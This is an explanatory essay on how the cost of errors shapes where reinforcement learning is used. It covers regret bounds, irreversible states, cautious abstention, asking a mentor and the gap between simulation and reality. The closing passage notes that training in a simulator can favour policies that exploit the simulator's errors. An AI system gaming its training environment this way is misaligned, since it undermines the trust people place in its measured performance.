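# How the cost of failure shapes deployment of trial-and-error learning systems

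## Learning by trial, and what an error costs

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to take by trying them and receiving a numerical reward. In supervised learning, the more common method, a person supplies the correct output for each example, whereas an RL system has only the reward to learn from. RL produced programs that beat world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and engineers have also used it to run cooling plants, control robots and choose what people see online.

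Learning by trial requires errors, because a system cannot find out that an action is bad unless it tries the action or has a record of someone else trying it. In a game, an error wastes a little computing time. On a live system, which runs a real process, an error can harm customers, damage equipment or lose money, sometimes irreversibly. This difference clearly affects where engineers let trial-and-error systems learn and act, but it is harder to say how much, because live systems also differ from games in several other ways.

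### The vocabulary, by way of a discount

A company might want software to decide each week which customers get 10 dollars off their next order. The state is the information the software has about a customer at that moment (how long they have been buying, when they last ordered, which discounts they have already had). The actions are sending the discount and not sending it. The reward is the profit the customer brings in that week, after the cost of any discount. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. It could be "send a discount to anyone who has not ordered for 60 days" or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers.

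The largest reward this week is not the goal. A discount may win an order today and teach the customer never to pay full price again. So the system tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time, which researchers call the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is this week's reward, r₁ next week's, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a dollar of profit ten weeks away is worth about 35 cents now. Delayed rewards also make it hard to tell which action led to an outcome. If a customer leaves in June, the cause may be the discount the company withheld in May, the one it gave too freely in January, or a competitor.

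Suppose the company has only sent discounts to customers who had stopped ordering. Its records don't show how a discount affects loyal customers, and the obvious way to find out is to send them some. If 1,000 loyal customers take 10 dollars off orders they would have placed anyway, the company has paid 10,000 dollars to learn that the idea was bad. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. The resulting loss is measured as regret, which is the reward lost over a period compared with always taking the best action.

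An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as a single game or one customer's history from first order to last. A reset returns everything to a starting state so that the system can try again. The company has no real reset. New customers arrive, which helps, but a customer who has learned to wait for the January offer does not forget it.

The bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is a simpler version in which an action earns a reward but does not affect the situation that comes next. If a discount affected only this week's order, the company would face a bandit problem, and a wrong decision would cause only one bad outcome. In full RL, an action also changes the state, so one error can leave the system in one that even perfect decisions afterward cannot get it out of. Much of the theory assumes this cannot happen.

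The same terms apply to physical equipment. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe an RL system that ran the chiller plants of a university campus and a large mixed-use building. The state was 50 measurements, recorded every five minutes. An action set 12 controls, including target temperatures and which machines were on. The reward was the negative of the energy used in those five minutes. At each step, the program discarded actions that it predicted would break a limit. Then, with a set probability, it explored, favouring actions whose effects its neural networks disagreed about. Otherwise it took the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after applying a penalty for uncertainty. In three-month trials, the system alternated days with the existing rule-based controller and used about 9% less energy at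 one site and 13% less at the other.

### Why games suit the method

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes one of RL's early successes, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its neural network started with random numbers, so its first moves were random. It played so badly at first that games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, while human games usually take 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces, with no expert hints, played at a strong intermediate level. To learn the same way, the discount company would have to mail offers at random until a pattern emerged, and pay for every wasted one.

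Several features of backgammon made learning by trial and error practical. The rules are exact, so the program could work out each new position without a physical board. Each game ends with a clear score. Setting up another game takes no effort, so only computing time limits the number of games. Tesauro also credits the dice, which added exploration by taking the program into positions it would not have reached by choice.

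Later systems used far more practice. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) in twelve, and 21 million of Go in 34 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its developers gave it the exact rules and a score of 1, 0 or −1 for a win, a draw or a loss. OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months, according to OpenAI (2019).

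Dota is messier than chess. One match takes about 20,000 decisions, and Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a reward for winning was not enough, so they added points for things like collecting resources. The game's publisher also changed the rules during training. The program trained for only 180 days of the ten months, and restarts and returns to earlier versions took up the rest. Because Dota is a game, the team lost only time when they went back to an earlier version.

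In all of these cases, a practice game cost the same however badly the program played, because a bad move used as much electricity as a good one. Training OpenAI Five was expensive overall, but no single error could add to the cost. On a live system, a single error can add to it.

Learning on a live system also limits the number of trials. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator (a program that imitates the live system) and only one real plant at each site, which produced around 300 samples a day. At its peak, OpenAI Five learned from batches of 2.9 million time steps. A plant would need about 27 years to produce that many samples, but the building's manager expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

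Resets are easy to overlook because standard software supplies them automatically. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that typical experiments run thousands or millions of trials and reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. When a real robot is learning to close a door, a person has to reopen it after each success. The researchers suggest that one intervention every few hours or days, or every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, is more practical. When they made resets scarce in simulated tasks, both standard methods and methods designed to work without resets struggled and often got stuck. A robot cannot recover from some states, such as when its arm has pushed an object out of reach.

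The people who built these programs acknowledged their dependence on simulation. Tesauro warned in 1995 that robotics and finance might lack the main advantage of games, the ability to simulate everything, and that a trader might have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that its method could need an impractical amount of experience outside a game or simulator, though it had also trained a robot hand entirely in simulation and then run it on the physical device. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to carry over to two-team contests that a developer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, a description that fits very little in business or medicine.

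Newer methods need much less practice than these. One common test, used in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), allows a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or just under two hours of play per game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a program from recordings alone to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An argument against live RL that rests only on the 45,000 years is therefore out of date. However, the recordings came from a game, where human players can fail as often as they like.

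### The parts of a failure's cost

An error can be costly in several ways, which can vary separately. The most obvious is the size of the loss. A misdirected discount might lose a company 10 dollars, while a badly wrong dose can kill a patient. Another is whether the harm can be reversed. The company can cancel an offer but may not win back a customer who left in annoyance. In robotics, *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) lists irreversible damage among the risks of unsafe actions during learning, and adds that practice wears out the hardware even when nothing goes wrong.

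Delayed feedback matters because a fault does harm until someone notices it. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, name online advertising and drug therapy as fields where a reward can take months to arrive. A faulty policy also makes the same wrong choice for everyone in the same situation at once, whereas a salesperson with poor judgement affects only their own customers. The people harmed may not be the ones running the trial. If customers bear the harm and the reward counts only company profit, the reward gives the system no incentive to avoid that harm.

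Size, repetition and delay multiply one another. For a fault that repeats, a rough estimate is:

total loss ≈ loss per case × cases per day × days until someone notices

A mistaken $10 discount given to 2,000 people a day costs $600,000 over 30 days, but $20,000 if someone catches it after one day. A trivial error that goes unnoticed can therefore cost more than a serious one that sets off an alarm immediately. This calculation doesn't work for irreversible errors, where even one case may be too many.

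The ratings below are rough judgements for a typical case of each setting.

| Setting | Size of one error | Can anyone undo it? | Delay before anyone notices | Cases that share a fault | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game (practice) | Almost nothing | Yes, with a new game | Until the game ends | Every practice game, harmlessly | The developer, in computing time |
| Choice of advertisement | Very small | Mostly | Seconds for a missed click, months for lost customers | Up to millions of users | Advertiser and website, sometimes the user |
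| Building cooling | Small to moderate: wasted energy, discomfort, at worst damaged equipment | Usually, by returning to the old controller | Minutes to weeks | One plant and the buildings it serves | Owner and occupants |
| Drug dosing | Up to a death | Often not | Hours to months | Every patient treated under the policy | The patient |

Errors in advertising and drug dosing are similar in delay and shared faults, but at opposite extremes in size and reversibility. A single scale of severity would hide that pattern. The consequences of an error also depend partly on design. Cooling falls between advertising and drug dosing partly because engineers restricted what the RL program could do. The building's own control system checked each of the program's actions and could change it before it reached the equipment. Luo and colleagues also had to respect 59 limits on actions, with no exceptions,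 and 24 limits on measurements, for which the managers tolerated small violations.

### Nine challenges, and which of them come from the cost of failure

The 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who worked at Google and DeepMind, gives nine reasons why RL had done so well in simulation but spread so slowly elsewhere. The list draws on experience and the literature, and the paper does not measure how much each reason matters. One way to sort the reasons is to imagine that errors on the live system did no harm and nothing else changed, then ask which difficulties would go away.

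| Challenge | Would free errors remove it? |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records that another policy produced | Mostly: engineers could train on the live system instead, if slowly |
| Learning on the live system from few samples | Partly: exploration could be bolder, but the system would be just as slow |
| Very many possible states and actions | No |
| Safety limits that the system must never, or rarely, break | Yes |
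| Conditions that are partly hidden or that change over time | No |
| Rewards that are unclear, combine several goals or must reflect risk | Partly: worry about the worst case would go, confusion about goals would stay |
| Operators who want to understand the policy | Partly: they would need less reassurance |
| Decisions that must come fast enough for the live system | No |
| Delays in sensors, equipment or rewards | No |

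Only the safety limits disappear completely. Four other challenges shrink, and four stay the same. Some of these classifications are debatable, especially the one about operators, since people may want to understand a machine they own even when it can do no harm. But many of them would have to change before the list was about failure cost alone.

Experiments support the rows marked "No". In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained two of the best algorithms of the time on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid figure walk. They then added the challenges, first separately and later several together. In combination, even mild versions made both algorithms fail quickly. A simulated fall does no harm, so the harm errors cause cannot explain that result.

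The cooling project ran into much the same list in practice. Luo and colleagues name six obstacles: complex limits on what the system may do, scarce data, changing conditions, decisions made under time pressure, separate operating modes for warm and cold weather, and actions that take effect on very different time scales. The first is the most directly about harm, and the second is partly about it. They gave up on controlling the order in which the chillers switch on and off, because that choice changes only every few weeks and their program worked in five-minute steps. The similarity between the two lists is not quite independent confirmation, because the two teams share several members.

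More recent work from other settings suggests the same conclusion. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) traces many of the difficulties to how engineers state the problem: what the system can observe, which actions it can take, and how the reward weighs competing goals. Its evidence comes from one installation in a research factory built for controlled trials, where errors presumably have less serious consequences than in a working plant, so it may understate the role of the cost of failure. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey mainly of systems that interact with people, identifies two central problems: the large amounts of exploration data a system would need are often unavailable, and the setting changes enough to force a redesign. Cost accounts for at least part of the first problem, but not the second.

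The two kinds of difficulty also make each other worse. In the cooling plants, sensors drifted out of calibration and heat exchangers slowly clogged with scale and dirt. These changes are unrelated to how much harm an error does, but a policy that no longer fits its plant makes more errors. Where an action takes weeks to show its effect, those errors accumulate before anyone sees the first one.

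## Why standard learning methods assume that mistakes can be undone

### When a test pays for itself

Suppose the company with the discount software wants to test a bolder offer on 100 customers. Each trial has a 1% chance of a serious failure, such as a valuable customer taking offence and leaving, so the test causes one failure on average. There is also a 10% chance that the new offer is better, in which case it will earn $2 more than the old one, after all costs, on each of the next 10,000 decisions. The expected gain from testing is 0.10 × $2 × 10,000 = $2,000, so the test pays only if a failure costs less than that. The table varies the cost of a failure and keeps everything else fixed.

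| Cost of one failure | Expected result of the test | Later decisions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$2,000 | 0 |
| $100 | +$1,900 | 500 |
| $2,000 | $0 | 10,000 |
| $10,000 | −$8,000 | 50,000 |
| $50,000 | −$48,000 | 250,000 |

Actual results can vary widely around these averages. There is a 37% chance that 100 trials produce no failures, so the company could run the test in the bottom row and conclude that it was a bargain.

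The right-hand column matters most for the theory of learning, because theorists mostly study what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit. Enough later decisions will repay any failure, however expensive, provided that those decisions still take place. Suppose each decision now earns 5 dollars, a single failure would close the company, and the test has a 63% chance of closing it. Over N later decisions, the company can expect about 1.9N dollars if it runs the test and 5N if it doesn't. A larger N doesn't help, because the loss grows as fast as the gain.

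### Regret and optimism

Regret has an exact definition. In the bandit problem, regret after T decisions is:

R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ(a) is the average reward of action a, μ* is the average reward of the best action, and a₁ to a_T are the actions the program took. If the best offer earns 5 dollars per customer and the program picks a 4-dollar offer 300 times, its regret is 300 dollars. Theorists usually look for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. By this standard, one error that costs 1,000 dollars counts the same as 1,000 errors that cost a dollar each.

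The simplest method in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is a general version of the company's test. The program tries each action N times and then keeps the one with the best average. With two actions, and leaving out constants, its regret is at most about:

N + T × √(log T / N)

The first term is the regret from the trials, and the second is the regret from choosing the wrong action afterwards because the averages were noisy. More trials raise the first and lower the second, and the best number of trials gives a total regret of roughly T to the power 2/3.

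This proof relies on losses being limited in two places. The textbook restricts every reward to the range from 0 to 1, so N wasted trials lose at most N. It also sets aside the rare case in which the averages are badly misleading, because that case has a probability of about 1 in T⁴ and the losses in it total at most T. If one decision could lose any amount, neither step would work. The textbook lists bounded rewards among its three essential assumptions, though it uses the range from 0 to 1 only for convenience.

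Better methods decide as they go which action to try next. Many of them give each action a score, called an upper confidence bound, and take the action with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 log T / n)

The number n is how many times the program has tried the action. After 10,000 decisions, an action with an average of 0.7 over 1,000 tries scores 0.84. Another with an average of 0.2 over ten tries scores 1.56, so the program tries that one next. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. The program may discover that the little-known action is useful. If the action is bad, its score soon falls and the program moves on after a small loss.

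The program has no average reward for an action it has never tried, so these methods usually begin by trying every action once. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) assumes such a first round when it derives regret bounds for four well-known optimistic methods from essentially one proof. If one of the actions is lethal, the harm occurs in this first round, before the scores have influenced any choice.

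Pessimism under uncertainty reverses the rule by subtracting the uncertainty term, so the program takes the action whose worst plausible value is highest. In the example, the familiar action now scores 0.56 and the other −1.16, so the program chooses the familiar one. This protects it from a disastrous trial, but it may never discover that the other action was better.

### Ways back

In full reinforcement learning, a ceiling on each loss is not enough, because an action can also leave the system in a worse state. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) use a number called the diameter to measure how hard it is to recover. For every pair of states, they take the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one to the other. The diameter, D, is the largest of these averages.

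Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic about whole environments. It considers every version of the environment that is still plausible given the data, picks the version that offers the highest reward, and follows the best policy for that version until it has enough new data to recalculate. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that its regret is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

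except with a small probability δ. The diameter appears because an exploratory action can lead into a bad region that takes up to D steps to leave. If some state has no way out, D is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The bound also grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible reward. A cleverer algorithm could not remove the diameter, since Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for large enough problems, every algorithm has a regret of at least 0.015 × √(DSAT) in some environment.

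Even where recovery is possible, the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. With 20 states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and δ at 5%, the upper bound is larger than the greatest possible loss until about 2.3 billion steps have passed. The bound describes the worst case, and the algorithm may do far better in an ordinary problem, but an engineer could not rely on the guarantee for a plant that makes one decision every five minutes.

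Resets also make every mistake recoverable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a program that can restart an Atari game has little reason to explore it carefully, whereas a robot near a cliff has to avoid some mistakes without any training examples of them.

Researchers often call the assumption that there is always a way back "ergodicity", but they use the word in different ways. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. Jaksch and colleagues call that "communicating" and keep "ergodic" for environments where every policy eventually reaches every state. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the term to a chain of states with no choices, and also requires that the chain does not get stuck in a cycle. For safety, what matters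 is whether a way back exists. Moldovan and Abbeel write that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

Instead of assuming that mistakes can be undone, a learning method can require that the system stay able to recover. Whenever someone ends the experiment, the system must be able to return to its home state with at least a chosen probability, such as 80%. A list of forbidden states isn't enough to ensure this, because the same action can be part of both a safe plan and an unsafe one. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either. Suppose the route home is equally likely to be the upper path or the lower path, and the wrong one is fatal. The system doesn't know which path to take, so it has only a 50% chance of getting home.

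Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check, and accept that the system may explore less than it safely could. In their simulations, which included Martian terrain, this method explored better than standard methods when some states had no way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a related test with a simulated Mars rover. A version that checked only the safety of the next step soon reached a place from which it had no safe path onward. A version that checked only for a way back treated every place as reachable, so it had no protection from dangerous slopes. The version with both checks explored the safe ground around a crater without entering it.

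Some theorists avoid the problem by changing what they count as regret. They compare the program with the best policy from its current state, rather than with the policy that would have avoided its earlier mistakes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, as a result, "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally." The agent counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there, even though its rewards are terrible.

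Cohen and colleagues then prove that a program that meets this standard in every environment a computer could simulate will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they count as incapacitation. They assume that the environment does not offer almost perfect rewards forever. The program must keep trying every action, because one it has not tried enough might always turn out to be better. If an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the program each time, 5,000 tries destroy it with a probability of 99.3%. The theorem shows that the strongest guarantees of finding the best policy are incompatible with staying out of danger. It doesn't predict that a particular system will fail, because it covers an infinite stretch of time and a demand that no engineer would make of a real product.

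### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a program that must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). The program has no information about which is which, and it cannot undo its choice.

No learning method helps here. The program can only guess, and half the time it will be wrong. If Heaven pays 1 per step and Hell pays 0, a wrong guess produces a regret of T − 1, nearly the largest possible. More computing power would not change this, and neither would a better rule for exploring, because the only experiment that gives any information is also the irreversible act. Optimism and pessimism are equally useless, since the evidence about the two actions is identical. A guarantee against disaster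 therefore needs some knowledge that the program did not get by trial and error. Four kinds appear most often in the research:

| Kind of knowledge | Effect on the Heaven or Hell choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known constraints | Rule out Hell before the first choice | Someone must already have identified every dangerous action |
| A safe default action | Adds a third option that does no harm | A program that always takes it learns nothing |
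| Similarity between cases | Helps if evidence exists from a similar choice | Cases that look alike may differ in the way that matters |
| A mentor to ask | Points out the right action | The mentor must be competent and available in time |

Known constraints are the most direct solution. For example, the cooling project's 59 limits on actions came from people who already understood the equipment. Keeping a system within such limits while it learns is a separate engineering problem. The other three kinds leave more for the program to learn, and researchers usually combine them.

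### Learning when to hold back

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) combines a safe default with similarity and does not use a mentor. The program already has a policy that works well in familiar cases and only has to decide when to use it. In each round, it sees a new case and either commits, which means following the policy, or abstains, which means doing nothing. For the discount company, the policy might be tuned on typical household customers, and the unfamiliar cases might be hospitals and wholesalers.

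The program represents each case as a list of n numbers, x. The most familiar case is all zeros, and a case's distance from it, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar the case is. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while committing gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut chose these uneven limits because one action can be catastrophic but is rarely enormously beneficial. They also assume that committing is worthwhile in the most familiar case, and that the reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance between cases. When the program abstains, it does not find out what committing would have earned.

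The first theorem concerns programs that commit in the first round regardless of the case, as a method that tries everything once would. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − ‖x‖, and the first case is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The possible losses are 1, 3, 7 and so on, which contribute 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on to the expected regret when multiplied by their probabilities. These contributions never shrink and there are infinitely many of them, so the expected regret is infinite after a single decision. Waiting a fixed number of rounds first, or committing with some fixed probability, doesn't help.

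The theorem requires a distribution of cases whose average distance is infinite, and no real company can lose an infinite amount, so it is best read as a warning about averages. If very unusual cases occur often enough and losses grow with unfamiliarity, the rarest cases determine the expected loss from a careless trial, and a hundred ordinary trials provide little information about them.

The second theorem shows that caution is not always enough. Suppose every case is very unfamiliar, at distance T, where T is the number of rounds. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In another, with L equal to 1, it earns 1 − T. With 10,000 rounds, a program that never commits gives up 10,000 in the first world, and a program that commits even once loses 9,999 in the second. Committing is the only way to find out which world is the real one, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.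 This is close to the Heaven or Hell problem. A safe default is available, but there is no familiar case to start learning from.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut offer an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region around the most familiar case, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T (about 13 for 500,000 rounds).
2. Divide the region into small boxes, so that cases in the same box have similar rewards.
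3. Abstain whenever a case falls outside the region.
4. Inside the region, commit until the evidence from a box shows that committing there does harm, then abstain in that box permanently.

Step 4 still uses an optimistic estimate. The program calculates an upper estimate of the reward in each box and keeps committing unless even that estimate is negative. The radius adds caution by limiting how bad a single trial can be. By design, the algorithm still makes mistakes, but only ones small enough to tolerate over T rounds.

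Liaw and Plaut prove that the cautious algorithm's regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of cases. They also ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds in which a single number described each case. A standard optimistic method did well when committing was always good, and caution had no benefit there. The optimistic method also did well when committing was harmful far from the familiar case but such distant cases were rare. It failed badly only when these harmful cases were fairly common, and there the cautious algorithm succeeded. These are toy problems with invented rewards, but they suggest that severe losses make optimism a bad strategy only if the program meets the dangerous cases often enough.

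For the guarantee to hold, the algorithm must be given L, the amount of noise in the rewards and the number of rounds, although a standard trick removes the need for the last. Cases must also arrive independently from a distribution that does not change. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is strictly irreversible, because enough rounds can make up for any finite loss. Their model is therefore closer to the company that loses 50,000 dollars than to the company that closes.

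The method also scales badly with the number of measurements, n. Leaving aside rare distant cases, the main part of the regret grows like T to the power (n+1)/(n+2), multiplied by logarithms. Even without the logarithms, which increase the regret further, reducing the average loss per round to a tenth of its starting scale takes about 10^(n+2) rounds. That is 1,000 rounds for one measurement, a trillion for ten, and 10^52 for the 50 measurements in the cooling project. The number of rounds grows this fast because each added measurement multiplies the number of boxes. Liaw and Plaut suggest that the method could improve if a few underlying factors explained most of the variation, or if evidence from one box also counted towards its neighbours.

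### Asking a mentor

A program can ask a mentor what to do instead of testing a dangerous action itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a program that can ask a person what they would do in the current case. The paper assigns each decision a probability of being safe and multiplies these probabilities to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. A program that is 99.9% safe on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them. A small average error is therefore not enough, and the total risk must go to zero.

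The first result is that, in the worst case, a program that asks its mentor about an ever smaller share of cases will almost certainly end in catastrophe, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe. This can happen when cases lie along a line made up of many short stretches, and the right action in one stretch is unrelated to the right action in the next. The program never asks about most of the stretches, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and these risks accumulate.

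Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for ordinary learning methods to pick up. Both the added risk and the rate of questions can then go to zero. The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to full reinforcement learning, where the program must also earn reward and nobody resets it. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the program looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that action. If the case is similar enough, the program takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

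This use of similarity can go wrong. In an X-ray, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry much the same risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a program that compared only sizes would treat two very different cases as alike. The proof assumes that the program can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues describe the equivalent practical task, detecting unfamiliar inputs, as a major open problem.

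The number of questions is also large. For T decisions and n measurements, it grows roughly like T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Over a million decisions, leaving out constants, this is about 32,000 questions with one measurement, 534,000 with ten and 873,000 with 50. A hospital that had to consult a doctor on 87% of decisions would save little of the doctor's time. Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and expect that an initial set of records could considerably reduce the number of questions.

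A mentor can also solve the main problem with pessimism, which is that a pessimistic program hardly explores. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised program that plans for the worst environment it still considers plausible and sometimes hands the decision to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least about as well as the mentor and hands over less and less often. Given an assumption about the environments it considers, it can also, with high probability, avoid causing any event that has never happened before, without its designers having to list the events that worry them. This is possible in principle, but nobody could run the program on a real task.

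*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a robot-learning method that gives irreversible states a reward slightly below the lowest the task itself can produce. The robot learns to avoid actions that lead to them, so people need to watch and step in less often. It still enters some of these states during training, which is acceptable if a person can pick it up again.

### Is doing nothing safe?

Liaw and Plaut give abstaining a reward of exactly zero in every case. That is nearly true for a discount, since a customer who receives no offer is mostly no worse off. It is much less true of moving machines. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a beginner learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first stays low enough to land it safely by switching it off. At 50 metres, switching it off destroys it. This default is safe only in some states, and the pilot has to limit exploration to stay in them.

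Leaving the controls alone is also risky in a car, which covers 28 metres every second at 100 kilometres an hour. Stopping is harmless in an empty car park but dangerous in a motorway lane. Stopping also affects what happens next, while in Liaw and Plaut's model the next case arrives regardless of what the program did. If a human driver needs five seconds to take over, the car travels about 140 metres at that speed before they have control.

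In medicine, the disease continues while the program abstains. Withholding a new drug from someone with a mild complaint may do almost no harm. But if a patient has a 20% chance of dying untreated and the drug has a 2% chance of killing them, abstaining is probably more dangerous if the drug works reasonably well. When the outcome of doing nothing is well understood, theorists can measure every reward relative to it. When that outcome is unknown and could be very bad, both options are dangerous, and the program faces the Heaven or Hell problem again.

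In a hospital, "do nothing" would usually mean that a doctor decides as before. Those decisions sometimes fail too, so only the additional failures count against a test. In the break-even calculation, 100 trials with a 1% failure rate caused one failure on average, and the test was worth running only if that failure cost less than 2,000 dollars. If the existing policy already fails 0.8% of the time, the same trials add 0.2 failures on average, and the test is worth running as long as a failure costs less than 10,000 dollars.

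## Practising in simulation and the gap to the live system

Another way to limit the losses from failed trials is to run them in a simulator, where a failure uses only computing time. In the discount company's break-even table, simulation moves every test to the top row. The policy can fail as often as necessary during training and be competent before it is deployed on the live system. However, it learned that competence in the simulator, and the live system may behave differently.

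### Building a simulator

A racing drone makes a good example because its simulator is small enough to describe. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, present the control software with which their team won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where their drone also beat three human world champions. They built the controller in four steps:

1. They described the drone with 17 numbers, including its position, its speed and how fast each motor turns, and wrote equations that predict those numbers a hundredth of a second later.
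2. They fitted about 30 constants in the equations, such as the thrust of the propellers and the drag of the air, mostly to data from fast flights. To find out how the drone's weight was distributed, they took off its propellers and threw it spinning through the air.
3. They let a neural network practise in the simulator, where it gained points for progress towards the next gate and lost ten points for a crash.
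4. They copied the finished network to the real drone without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer.

Engineers usually repeat these steps. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the policy on the real machine, adjusting the simulator to match the results, and training again. The drone team had to do something similar when an early policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum power and overheated them. Temperature was not among the simulator's 17 numbers, so training had not penalized this way of flying. The team added a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands.

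Engineers call a simulator of one particular plant or organisation a digital twin. Like other simulators, a digital twin is a set of equations and fitted constants that can leave things out, although its name suggests an exact copy.

### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and its performance on the live system:

gap = | return in the simulator − return on the live system |

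Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, and use "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments. An inaccurate simulator does not always produce a bad policy, because the policy may not depend on the inaccurate part or may be able to correct for the error while running.

The most direct cause of the gap is wrong dynamics, meaning that the simulator predicts the wrong next state. Many robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and simplify the contact between them, because exact calculations would take too long. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model wrote control programs for a humanoid robot. On two tasks, the best programs succeeded in 93% and 67% of real trials, close to their simulated rates. Other programs that had done well in simulation succeeded less often on the real robot, mainly because contact and the robot's response to movement commands differed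 from the simulator.

A simulator can also leave out a variable altogether. Few robot simulators include the battery, although motors weaken as its voltage drops.

Simulated sensors tend to be too clean. A typical simulator adds random noise of a fixed size, while a real depth camera's errors vary with distance and with the surface in view. *FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to fetch objects entirely in simulation, and the final policy succeeded in 73% of real trials. The choice of a ready-made network to interpret the camera images was crucial. A reference version of the policy succeeded in 67% of simulated trials with one network and 42% with another, but with the second it never completed the full task on the real robot.

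The policy that scores best in simulation may cope badly with the delays of a real system. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two policies for a four-legged robot, one that had to save energy and one that did not. The second policy handled harder terrain in simulation but did no better on the real robot. When the researchers added a delay of 20 milliseconds to the simulator, the second policy's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47, while the energy-saving policy's rose from 0.19 to 0.26.

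The live system also changes after engineers have measured it, because joints loosen and motors behave differently when they are hot. Safety equipment can widen the gap too. For example, if a real robot slows down at a virtual wall that the simulator lacks, the policy will not have been trained to handle the slowdown.

The size of the gap varies a lot, even with one method. *RESET* (2026) tested four robots running programs that had improved through trial and error in simulation. Success fell from 97% in simulation to 91% on the first robot, from 96% to 95% on the second, and from 80% to 76% on the third. On the fourth, a humanoid, it fell from 84% to 33%. This larger drop was not predictable from the simulated results alone, since the humanoid had done better in simulation than the third robot.

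### Why a policy exploits the simulator's errors

Training in a simulator selects the policy that looks best there, and a policy can look best partly because of the simulator's errors. These errors therefore don't necessarily cancel out, even if they make some policies look better than they are and others worse.

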